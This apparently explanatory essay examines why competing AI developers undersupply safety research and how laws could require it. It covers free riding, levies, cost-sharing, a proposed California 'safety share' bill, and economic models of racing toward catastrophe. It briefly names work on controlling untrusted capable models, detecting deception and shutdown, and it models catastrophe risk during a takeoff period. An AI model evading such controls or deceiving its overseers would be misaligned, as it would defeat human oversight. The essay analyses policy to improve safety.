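# Requiring AI developers to provide public goods: safety research and shared evaluations in competitive markets

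## Why competing developers undersupply safety research, and how law could require it

AI safety research is work on preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. It includes methods for training a model to behave as its makers intend, tests for dangerous abilities before release, and tools for monitoring a model in use. Much of this work takes place at frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for the same customers, and each largely decides for itself how much money, staff and computing power to devote to safety.

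Some of what AI developers learn is useful to all of them. A good method for detecting whether a model can help someone build a weapon also works on rivals' models, and it can protect people who are not customers of any developer. Economists have long expected markets to undersupply such goods. In some older industries, the law has required firms to supply the missing good themselves or pay for it. A California proposal of October 2026 appears to be the only bill that would require AI developers to devote a "safety share", a set fraction of their research money, staff or computing power, to safety research. Because there is very little experience with such laws in AI, the case for or against them rests mostly on theory and on other industries.

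### Public goods and free riding

One party can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its supplier cannot easily keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses these two properties to sort goods into four types. An oil reserve is a private good, because burning the oil uses it up and the owner can keep others from taking it. A satellite network is a club good, because the operator can shut out people who do not pay, but one more user takes nothing from the rest. Ocean fish are a common good, because anyone can catch them and each catch leaves fewer for others. A stable climate is a public good, because it has both properties.

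A spillover is the part of a project's benefit that goes to parties who did not pay for it. Free riding means using a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A developer that publishes a better way of catching deceptive behaviour in models pays for the salaries and computing alone, while rivals can use the method for free. If each developer waits for the others to publish, they spend less in total than they would have chosen to spend together. Blomquist and colleagues expect AI safety in general to be underfunded in this way, because each company bears the costs of its own work but cannot capture the whole benefit.

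The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes a market failure that arises when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or falls on third parties. In these cases, the company that could have prevented the harm does not bear its full consequences. In the report's example, people use an AI system to create sexual images of someone without consent, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence on how effective these measures are in the long term.

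Harm that developers don't pay for and research spillovers are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other. If courts made every developer pay for all the harm its own models caused, each would gain more from its own safety work, but it would still earn nothing for the accidents that its published methods prevented at other companies. It would therefore still spend too little on research that others can copy. Liability today also falls far short of covering all harm. The report notes that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

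The size of the shortfall is uncertain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority, and press accounts of leading firms rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the survey records opinions about priorities and a tight launch schedule could explain a rushed test as easily as a spillover could. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and works for a company that underwrites AI risk, although that company did not fund the article.

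### Which safety work is public

Some safety work is profitable. A chatbot that invents company policies annoys customers, and banks hesitate to use an unreliable model in their core business. A firm that solved the problem would win many customers, so Trout expects competition to produce considerable investment in this kind of reliability. If developers could meet a legal duty with such work, the duty would change little and would encourage them to relabel work they would have done anyway as safety research.

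The supply of alignment methods, which aim to make a model's behaviour match its developer's intentions, is more mixed. Developers have put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the better-rated ones. It improves the product, and the next refinement usually costs little. Trout worries more about exploratory research, such as ways of controlling a capable model its operators do not trust, or designs with formal safety guarantees. A developer must pay for this research before knowing whether it will work, and a rival can copy the result from a paper. Public research grants are usually justified on these two grounds together.

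Evaluation tools also have large spillovers. Any number of developers can run the same open test suite, and a shared evaluation (a test whose method, tools or results are available to more than one developer) lets outsiders compare models on the same terms. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that these tools need active maintenance, unlike clean air. Someone has to repair faulty questions and write harder ones as models improve. A rule that funds only the first version would leave the free-rider problem in place a year later.

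A secret test set is useful only while few people have seen it. Once the questions circulate, a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score no longer shows that the model has the underlying ability. The test is close to a private good, because each additional reader makes it a little less useful to everyone else and the owner can keep people from seeing it. A law that forced its publication would ruin it, though the scores can still be public. Secrecy also makes quality harder to check, because it hides bad questions along with good ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists non-transparent datasets among the things that make benchmarks hard to assess.

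The label "public good" has further problems, several of which Blomquist and colleagues raise. Calling safety a shared responsibility may make it harder to hold accountable the few companies and states that create most of the risk. Private investment could also fall, because a company has less reason to pay for advances it must share. That objection seems strongest against a law that requires developers to publish their research but lets them decide how much to do. If the law also sets the amount, developers cannot simply stop, though they may still choose dull projects or assign them to weaker staff.

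The most practical objection Blomquist and colleagues raise is that safety research can be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. Incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms, monitoring tools and test protocols are fairly easy to separate, but technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising advanced models are not. For example, a better understanding of how a model produces its outputs, known as interpretability, may help both the people overseeing a model and the people building a stronger one. Developers can exploit this ambiguity by describing capability work as safety work, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing". They also consider cooperation between states. A state may hesitate to share safety advances that would strengthen a rival, and countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere may see safety requirements as an obstacle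 to their own development. The paper's recommendation is a research agenda rather than a policy.

### Four forms of obligation

A legislature can require safety research in several ways. One is a bundled obligation, which requires each developer to produce the public good itself, alongside its products. A required safety share is an example. The developer pays, its own staff do the work, and the public gets whatever the law requires the developer to publish.

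Under a separated obligation, developers have a duty to pay, usually through a levy like the research levies in some other industries, and another body produces the good. That body might be a university, a public institute or a new organisation. It has the advantage of having no product to launch, but it may not be able to examine a frontier model closely, and it may have to rebuild things that the developers already have.

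Under a cost-sharing order, one firm does the work and the rivals that use the result pay part of its cost. Data compensation for chemical safety tests works this way. But someone must be able to see who uses the result. That is easy when a company cites a study in an application to a regulator, and much harder when engineers read a paper and change how they train a model without saying so.

Pay-or-play lets each firm choose between doing the required work and paying into a fund. The idea has a history in universal service obligations, which require telephone or postal companies to serve unprofitable customers. Oxera's *Funding universal service* (2018), a consultancy study of the postal sector, lists it alongside compensation funds, state funding and competitive tendering. *Universal service obligations and competition* (Choné, Flochel and Perrot, 2000) compares it with a rule that puts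 the whole duty on the incumbent. Pay-or-play performed better when the only requirement was to serve everyone, but not when the law also banned price discrimination between places. Similarly, letting AI developers choose may work well if a safety law only requires that research get done, and less well if the law also sets conditions on how they do it.

Trout's proposal mixes these forms. If law required developers to insure against catastrophic harm, and they formed a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders), the insurer would have reason to fund safety research that reduced claims across its members. The members would in effect be joining a compulsory research venture. Trout concedes that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on their policyholders' existing products.

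Which form of requirement fits depends partly on whether one success is enough. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish "single best-shot" problems, where one breakthrough can serve everyone, from "weakest link" problems, where the least careful party sets the level of risk. A new technique for verifying software is a best-shot good, so having five developers each invent it would waste money. Access controls on powerful models are closer to the weakest-link case. Every developer needs its own, so requiring them from each developer duplicates little work.

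### A worked example

Consider three developers and one best-shot project, with all figures in millions of dollars. If someone completes the project and publishes the result, each developer gains 40 and the public gains 200, for a total of 320. The project costs 60 if a developer does it in-house and 150 if an outside body without access to the developers' models does it.

Without a law, no developer would start the project, because a developer acting alone would spend 60 to gain 40. Yet the project's value to society is more than five times its in-house cost.

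| Arrangement | Total cost | Each developer pays | Each developer's net gain | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obligation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bundled: three in-house projects | 180 | 60 | −20 | 140 |
| Separated: levy for an outside body | 150 | 50 | −10 | 170 |
| Cost-sharing: one in-house project | 60 | 20 | 20 | 260 |

All three forms of obligation are better than doing nothing. The bundled duty is the worst of the three because its second and third projects add 120 in costs without adding any benefit. The levy avoids that duplication, but the outside body's lack of access adds heavily to its cost. One in-house project with split costs is the cheapest by a wide margin, and it is the only arrangement that leaves the developers better off.

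Without an order, the three developers might fail to agree on a contract, even though paying 20 each would leave each of them 20 better off. Two of them would still find the project worthwhile without the third, since they would pay 30 each and gain 40, while the third would gain 40 for free. Each would therefore prefer to stay out and let the other two pay. Agreeing on research spending may also raise problems under competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) nonetheless proposes joint safety research by the leading laboratories as a way out of a race to the bottom.

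Whether the bundled duty or the levy is cheaper depends on the cost of each in-house project. With three developers, the bundled duty is cheaper if each project costs less than 50, because the three together then cost less than the outside body's 150. In general, the threshold is the outside body's cost divided by the number of developers, so with five developers it would drop to 30. It would also drop to 30 with three developers if they had to open their models to the outside body and this access cut the body's cost from 150 to 90.

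If the in-house cost were below 40, a developer would profit from the project even if it paid for everything, and the law would mainly be breaking a standoff in which each developer waits for another to go first. So in this example the bundled duty is both necessary and cheaper than the levy only when the in-house cost is between 40 and 50. That range is narrow, but real projects may differ from this one, since three teams can try three different approaches and independent replication has value in a young science. If the two extra projects together produced more than 30 of additional benefit, the bundled duty would be better than the levy even at the original cost of 60. They would have to produce more than 120 for it to be better than cost-sharing.

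Under pay-or-play, each developer would choose whether to do the work or pay into a fund, so the regulator would not need to know anyone's costs in advance. If the payment is 50, a developer that can do the work in-house for 45 does it, and one that would have to spend 60 pays instead. But the regulator would need to plan how to use the payments. If one developer does the work and two pay, the fund holds 100, which is too little to hire the outside body for 150. The fund might do better to reimburse the developer that did the work, which would make pay-or-play a form of cost-sharing.

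### The burden on a small entrant

The example assumes developers of equal size. Suppose instead that two have annual revenue of 6,000 each and the third, an entrant, has 300. A duty to run a project costing 60 would cost each large firm 1% of its revenue and the entrant 20%. A levy proportional to revenue that raised the same 150 as before would cost the entrant less than 4. An equal split under a cost-sharing order would cost it 20, or nearly 7% of its revenue, so the formula for dividing the cost matters as much as the choice of form.

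A large firm may therefore support a duty that costs every firm money, because it burdens competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. In the example, the bundled duty leaves a large developer 20 worse off, but the developer gains overall if the entrant gives up and its customers bring the developer more than 20 in extra profit. Support from incumbents is thus weak evidence that a proposal is good for safety, though it isn't evidence against the proposal either.

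It is less clear how much this matters at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a state-of-the-art general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend since 2020 continues. A company that can spend that much can bear a $60 million project. A fixed duty would do more damage to firms that train cheaper models. A law can exempt them with a threshold, but they would then free-ride on everyone else's research.

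### What competition does to safety spending

Competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one language model provider serves several competing businesses. His example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking harms the agency's reputation or gets it fined. The provider suffers neither loss and cares about safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

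The model runs in four steps. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains over a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides how much safety training to add. Finally the agencies compete by choosing how much to sell. An agency's cost per unit is

$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(k_i + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the provider's safety data and $k_i$ is the agency's own. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the provider's general data fits an agency's particular task less well. The term $b$ is the size of the avoidable accident cost, $\beta$ governs how quickly that cost falls as data accumulates, and $a$ is what remains even for a perfectly trained model.

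Each agency aims for a total level of safety and counts the provider's contribution toward it. When the provider does more, the agency does less, down to zero, but the total never falls. The agencies' target is generally higher than the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, which is a gain for that agency but only a transfer within the industry. By a rough calculation from Tsoy's formulas, a cut in one agency's unit cost is worth about 1.7 times as much to that agency as to the industry when there are three agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical.

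Adding competitors does not always make AI safer, because more agencies also means lower profits, and in the model each agency's own target falls as their number grows. Spending above the industry's optimum is also not necessarily too much. When consumers' gains are counted along with profits, two agencies never overspend, and three do so only if their services are close substitutes. That measure leaves out harm to consumers from accidents. Including this harm, as an appendix does, makes the result ambiguous, because safer models mean fewer accidents per use but also lower costs, which increases use.

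The provider's safety training helps every agency at once, which makes the provider the natural place to invest, but in bargaining it keeps only part of the value it creates. Under a subscription fee with equal bargaining power and $\rho$ at one half, it does a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, provided the agencies also do some of their own. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each bargains alone. Tsoy says only that the provider "may" underinvest, since rivalry between agencies pushes its investment up when they leave all the training to it.

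Tsoy then adds a legal minimum. A minimum for the agencies' finished systems has no effect if it is below their existing target. If it is higher, the agencies spend more and the provider spends at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider's model also never lowers the total, even though the agencies may cut back in response. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one business, weak regulation could backfire, but Tsoy does not reproduce that result. If the minimum is too high, however, businesses may refuse to adopt the technology or the provider may leave the market. Subsidizing the provider avoids the loss of profit, and the regulator could raise part of the money by taxing the same companies. This is similar to a levy, except that the provider does the safety work.

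These results depend on the strong assumptions that the businesses are alike, enforcement is perfect, and AI does not drive any of them out of the market. More important here, the main model has only one provider. Tsoy sketches a version with several and expects competition among them to change fees but not safety investment. The underinvestment he finds arises between a provider and its customers. Neither version includes the research spillover between rival developers on which the worked example depends.

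Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk from his model, which covers smaller errors that become rarer with more data. The exclusion matters because the pressure for safety in his model comes from businesses that lose money when accidents happen. Trout argues that this pressure largely disappears for catastrophes, which are too rare and uncertain for prevention to give a firm a reliable competitive advantage.

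Other models include the risk of catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This gives each firm a selfish reason to slow down, but under some conditions both still race forever. If the risk grows in proportion to how far the leading firm is past the threshold, faster safety progress does not rule out this outcome, even when the threshold rises almost as fast as firms can advance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as already familiar and tries to measure what drives the racing.

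The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* do not choose how much safety research to do, so the model cannot be used to test whether a safety share would work. But it does give a reason to be cautious about relying on one, because a mandate could raise the threshold faster and leave the firms just as willing to exceed it.

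## A required share of research for safety

In October 2026, Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed the Frontier AI Safety Act. KALW, a San Francisco radio station, reported in *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* that the plan would require major AI developers to put a percentage of their research into safety, disclose how much they invest in it, and submit to independent verification. Developers would have to meet all three requirements, but because the first is a percentage, a small entrant would not have to spend as much on safety research as Google DeepMind.

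Becker compared AI to an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would want to board. The comparison supports spending more on safety, but it doesn't establish how much more or whether developers would spend the money well.

### The status of the bill

KALW's headline says Becker is about to introduce the bill, while the article says he is already introducing it. The headline is almost certainly right, because the last day for introducing bills was 20 February, according to the California State Senate's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026). RCRC, an association of rural counties, reported in *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026) that both houses adjourned on 1 September and planned no further action in the two-year session. Under the Senate's calendar, the session formally ends on 30 November and the next one starts on 7 December,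 when Becker could introduce the bill in the ordinary way.

As of early December 2026, the act is an announced proposal that appears to have no public text, bill number, percentage or definition of a "major" developer. Becker may not have settled these details. In the week of the announcement, he was hosting a two-day forum where AI experts discussed what safety research exists, what is missing and what other accountability measures the state might need.

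Other laws and drafts give some idea of where he might set the threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers with revenue of more than $500 million whose models pass a computing threshold, according to *2026 Legislative Session Dates* (2025), a guide from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes Anthropic's proposed federal framework for developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The draft bill's duties concern testing, reporting and outside review, and the law firm's summary lists no required share of research for safety.

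The research test would suit a safety share because it measures the same spending from which the law would take a percentage. But the obligation would jump at $1 billion. With a 10% share, a developer that spent $999 million on research would owe nothing, and one that spent $1 billion would owe $100 million of safety work. Developers near the threshold would have a strong reason to book some research as another kind of expense. The legislature could avoid the jump by applying the percentage only to spending above $1 billion, although a developer would then need a research budget of $2 billion before it owed $100 million.

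Congress could also undo part of the act. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those subjects are closer to Becker's reporting and verification duties than to the research share itself, but the share would be hard to enforce if nobody could verify it. Senator Josh Becker has already opposed federal efforts to displace state AI rules, including an order aimed at state AI protections that he attacked in his office's *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025).

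### Earlier targets and current spending

The best-known target, at least one-third of AI research budgets, is older and higher than any a legislature has considered. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote that share to safety and ethical use, and they repeated the call in *Science* in 2024. They based the figure on a judgement about priorities, not on an estimate of what each extra dollar of safety research would achieve. "Ethical use" also includes a good deal of work unrelated to catastrophic risk, so a company could come much closer to one-third under their definition than under a narrow one.

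In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

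Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, safety research would have received less than the 20% figure implies, because the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, 20% of what it has today is 5% of what it will have in a year. OpenAI also published no schedule, so outsiders could not have told at any given time whether it was behind. A statute could fix both problems by requiring companies to devote a percentage of each year's total computing power to safety research. It would have to define that total, as OpenAI at least tried to do in its pledge.

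There is little good information about what developers now spend on safety. OpenAI has reportedly shifted 5 to 10% of its computing power to safety, and Anthropic announced staff reassignments at the end of November 2026. These facts don't show what share of research either company devotes to safety. OpenAI's 5 to 10% might include existing safety work or add to it, and a number of reassigned employees means little without knowing the size of the research staff and what those employees did before.

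Anthropic's stock-market debut in November may not help much either. American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total research and development expense, but not a separate figure for safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei as saying that AI will turn out very differently if people are "obsessed with safety" than if they pay it little attention, but investors and legislators can't work out from that what share of research spending goes to safety. A law that only required developers to publish their safety spending on a common definition, with no minimum, would provide information that hardly anyone outside the companies has. Legislators could then use it to see which minimum would require developers to spend more than they already do.

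### A percentage of what?

Becker's phrase, as KALW reports it, is a percentage of "research", which could mean money, staff or computing power. The choice of measure can determine whether a developer complies. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research, with $200 million for staff and $800 million for computing power. Its safety teams account for $60 million of the staff cost and $40 million of the computing cost. Under a 10% rule, the developer would pass if the share were measured by staff cost (30%), fail if it were measured by computing power (5%) and just pass if it were measured by total spending (10%).

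Spending is the easiest measure to tie to audited accounts, but developers have a lot of freedom in how they value it. A company that owns its chips can charge its safety team either what they cost to run or what an outside customer would pay. Staff pay is just as hard to value. The Los Angeles Times cites an estimate that nearly 600 Anthropic employees each made more than $100 million from stock options. If some of them work on safety, the company's safety spending could rise enormously with its share price, even if it did no additional research.

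Counting people avoids that problem but ignores differences between them, and it will become less informative as AI systems do more of the research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want developers to disclose how far they have automated particular research tasks, because most of that information stays inside the companies. Without this information, a regulator could see that a third of the researchers worked on safety and miss thousands of automated agents working on something else.

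Computing power is perhaps the scarcest input at a frontier developer, which already has to track it in order to allocate it. Measuring the required share in computing power would also have revealed the shortage of chips that the Superalignment team reportedly had. But some useful safety work, such as interviewing biologists about which steps in making a weapon are hard, takes time and expertise and very little computing power. A developer that had to meet its quota in computing power would have reason to favor large training experiments over such work, or to run the same experiment more times than it needed.

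A legislature must also choose whether the required share is a percentage of all computing power or only of the computing power used for research. A developer that uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers has a safety share of 5% of all computing power, but about 9% of research computing power. If the law uses all computing power, a developer can expand capability research by serving fewer customers and owe no more safety research. Basing the share on research computing power means that every expansion of capability research brings some extra safety research with it. At a required share of 25%, three additional units of capability research would require one additional unit of safety research.

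Of the three bases, computing power measured as a share of research use seems the hardest to inflate through prices or pay. A sensible law might still use two tests, such as minimum shares of computing power and staff, so that a developer could not comply with researchers who have no chips or with chips that nobody uses well.

### Relabelling

All of these measures depend on someone deciding which projects count as safety research. Suppose the same developer does 50 units of capability research and 5 of safety research. If 25% of its research had to be safety research, it would need 13.75 units out of 55. The developer could shift 8.75 units of real work from capability to safety, or it could leave every project unchanged and reclassify about 18% of its capability research as safety.

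A developer could try to count many kinds of research besides interpretability toward its safety share, including security work. AI companies sell services that find and patch software flaws before attackers can exploit them, and the Los Angeles Times complains that they profit from a problem their own models helped to create. The patches protect people, but customers already pay for them, so counting that research toward the share would add nothing.

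Because the mandate is meant to produce additional work, the right question in principle is whether the developer would have done the project without the law. Nobody can observe the answer, but a regulator could get closer to it by comparing each developer's spending with its own past spending. A jump in the safety share with no change in staff or projects would suggest that the developer had relabeled existing work. However, a law requiring developers to increase their past spending would place the heaviest demands on those that had already done a lot, while negligent developers would start from a low base.

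A list of qualifying work would be easier to enforce. The list could include tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for monitoring and shutting down models, and research on detecting deception, and exclude general reliability work and anything the developer sells as a separate product. Mixed projects could count at half their cost. Any such list would omit some valuable research, particularly ideas nobody had thought of when the legislature wrote it, so a regulator would need the power to add to it.

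Becker's independent verification could help if verifiers were independent of the developer they checked and saw project records and computing logs as well as totals. Even then, two competent verifiers could disagree about whether an interpretability project counts as safety research. A high required share makes this problem worse. At 6% of research, the developer in the example could comply with work that almost everyone would call safety. At 33%, it would have to either reorganise a large part of the company or argue that borderline projects count, which would cost less.

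### Would developers race faster?

Even if developers classify their work honestly and do more safety research, they might then feel able to advance faster, much as drivers with better brakes may drive closer to the car in front. The economist Li Gan examines this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model that includes a case where every developer must use 25% of its computing power for safety.

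Three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research. The safety share is fixed from outside, and customers get the remainder. At each moment the rate at which a catastrophe might occur is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

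$F$ is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and $\dot{F}$ is how fast it grows. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and $k(F)$ is the danger added by each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

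A developer that goes faster reaches the dangerous levels with less safety knowledge, but it also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. It stops speeding up at the point where

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

$V$, on the left, is the hazard that one more month of delay would remove. The right-hand side contains the number of developers $N$, the monthly discount rate $r$, the strength $\kappa$ with which a head start improves the odds of winning, and the prize's share $\pi$ of the industry's final value. With three developers, the right-hand side is 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the developers would accept any month of delay that removed at least 0.25%.

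In the baseline, each developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan sets all four figures in advance rather than deriving them from the model. The length and the probability come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the 5% and chooses $\kappa$ so that the developers settle on 50%.

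More safety computing produces knowledge at a diminishing rate. If $s$ is the safety share, the speed of learning relative to the baseline is

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/0.05}$$

Half of baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share devoted to safety. Raising that share from 5% to 25% therefore multiplies safety computing by five but makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

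The table compares Gan's results for higher safety shares with some alternatives. The fourth row, the customer column and several durations are calculations from Gan's equations and reported shares.

| Rule for all three developers | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with 5% for safety | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 months | 75% |
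| Race with 10% for safety | 59% | 10% | 31% | 17 months | 67.5% |
| Race with 25% for safety | 75% | 25% | 0% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| 25% for safety, capability held at 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 18 months | about 46% |
| 5% for safety, capability held at 10% | 10% | 5% | 85% | 28 months | 52% |
| Common rule that maximises joint payoff | 0.06% | 5% | 95% | 69 months | 6% |

With a 25% safety share, developers raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, the most the mandate allows. Safety research has already removed much of the hazard, so a month of delay now reduces it by less, while a month's head start is worth as much as before. The risk of catastrophe falls by about 21 points, compared with about 29 if developers had stayed at 50%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the gain. The mandate still makes catastrophe much less likely, so the offset is a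 reason to expect less from it but not to reject it.

The safety share looks better than Gan's emphasis suggests when the third and fifth rows are compared. Holding capability research at 10% produces nearly the same risk as the 25% safety share, but the period takes 28 months instead of 16, so society would get the benefits of advanced AI a year later for almost no additional safety. However, the developers in the third row have stopped serving customers, while those in the fifth use 85% of their computing power to serve them.

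Gan's model leaves current sales out of developers' payoff, so they can stop serving customers. Real companies need the revenue and could not do this, so the model probably exaggerates how much capability research would expand. More seriously, Gan notes that a developer free to choose its safety share would move all the customers' computing power into safety, since it loses nothing by doing so. The model therefore cannot explain why developers spend too little on safety today or why it would take a law to make them spend more.

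The model also simplifies in the opposite direction by assuming that more hardware doesn't speed up safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a 5% share is eight times as much hardware after 18 months. If that hardware does help, a required share would achieve more than the table shows. The size of the risk is also very uncertain. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, and if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of $\kappa$ makes 50% capability research an equilibrium. The direction of the offset seems more credible than any of the percentages.

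The effect of the race on a required safety share depends partly on what the share is a percentage of. Gan fixes safety as a percentage of all computing power, while Becker's proposal refers to research. In this model, switching to a share of research would make no difference at 25%, because developers that have stopped serving customers use all their computing power for research anyway. For a company that must keep serving customers, a share of research would be stricter, because expanding capability work would require more safety work too. The legislature could also cap capability research while requiring the safety share, as in the fourth row. That combination has lower risk than either the 25% share alone or the 10% cap alone, and it leaves a quarter of computing power for customers. It would also make the state responsible for setting the speed of AI development, which is a far larger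 step than anything KALW describes in Becker's bill.

### Making the results public

A safety share regulates how much developers put into safety research. Becker's reporting duty, as KALW describes it, covers these investments. A developer could satisfy it by publishing one number a year while keeping every finding secret, so rivals would learn nothing they could use.

A developer that finds a better way to control its own model makes the public safer, even if it keeps the method secret from rivals. Gan's safety share works entirely in this way, with each developer building up its own knowledge. But the developers then don't learn from each other's research, and all three may pay to make the same discovery.

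The model gives a rough idea of how much sharing might help. Gan separately considers safety research that is twice as productive, with the safety share still at 5%. The risk in a race falls to 44%, even though developers again speed up as far as they can, compared with 53.6% when the share is raised to 25%. If publication by all three developers doubled how fast each one learned, it would therefore reduce risk more than a fivefold increase in private safety research. Doubling is optimistic, because their discoveries would overlap and developers already publish some of their work. Still, the comparison suggests that a duty to publish could matter as much as the size of the required share, and it would use far less computing power.

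Publishing capability research has a different effect in the model. If every developer shared all its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real companies delay publication, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. A law that monitored safety computing would not have this effect because it would not make any findings public.

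A publication duty would need exceptions. Detailed results from a weapons test could help someone build the weapon, and secret test questions lose their value once they circulate. A verifier could read the full results and confirm that the public version left out only what the law allowed. Developers might also choose the safety projects whose publication would harm them least, which would tend to be those far removed from their best models. Requiring them to give outside researchers access to methods and models, as well as papers, would make it harder to meet the duty this way.

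### Reallocating research after a threshold

A permanent safety share costs money whether or not AI becomes dangerous. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would redirect research only if slowing down became necessary. They worry that AI could automate AI research and speed up progress with little warning. Under their proposal, the government would first specify the level of automation likely to pose severe risks. Once developers passed that level, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

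They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they look for policies that would do little harm if the danger never appeared. Such a policy should affect only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the use of existing AI, and cost little if automated research turned out to be unimportant. It should also avoid disadvantaging cautious developers or creating a regulator that a few companies could capture. Becker's share would treat cautious developers reasonably well, since those already doing enough safety research would not have to change anything. It does worse on cost, because a company spending $5 billion a year on research would owe $500 million of safety work at a 10% share, even if its models never approached the dangerous level.

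Waiting also has a drawback, because safety research takes time to become useful. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which developers cross in the last three months. Three months of safety research at the baseline rate would reduce the hazard by less than a quarter. Reallocation would give developers more time by slowing capability research, but a company with few safety researchers and no established methods could not use that time well. Fist and colleagues accept that their strategy would be impossible without preparation, and recommend building up government expertise and developing verification technology now. A modest permanent share would also help developers prepare by giving each of them a trained staff to expand.

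The government would also have to know when a developer had crossed the threshold. Much of the relevant work happens on unreleased models that companies use internally. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce summarising catastrophic risks from internal use, and Fist and colleagues support legally requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk. They oppose a mandate to publish the science of AI progress and prefer that companies share it voluntarily. Their opposition seems a weak point in a plan that relies on noticing a rapid change in research productivity, though reports made only to the government could fill much of the gap.

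Relabelling would still be a problem under reallocation. Developers would want to call their riskiest work ordinary, as well as wanting to call their work safety research, as they do under a safety share. The second category of destination is also broad, so a developer could move computing power from research to customers and count it as spreading the benefits of AI. In Gan's model, this reduces risk by slowing capability research, but it adds nothing to safety knowledge. A government that wanted more safety research would have to reserve part of the reallocated resources for it.

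Developers will not reach the threshold at the same time. If the incentive applied only to the first company to cross it, that company would have to slow down while the others caught up. In Gan's three-developer model, when one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. When all three cut to 0.06%, the risk falls to 6%.

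## Levies and pooled funds for safety research

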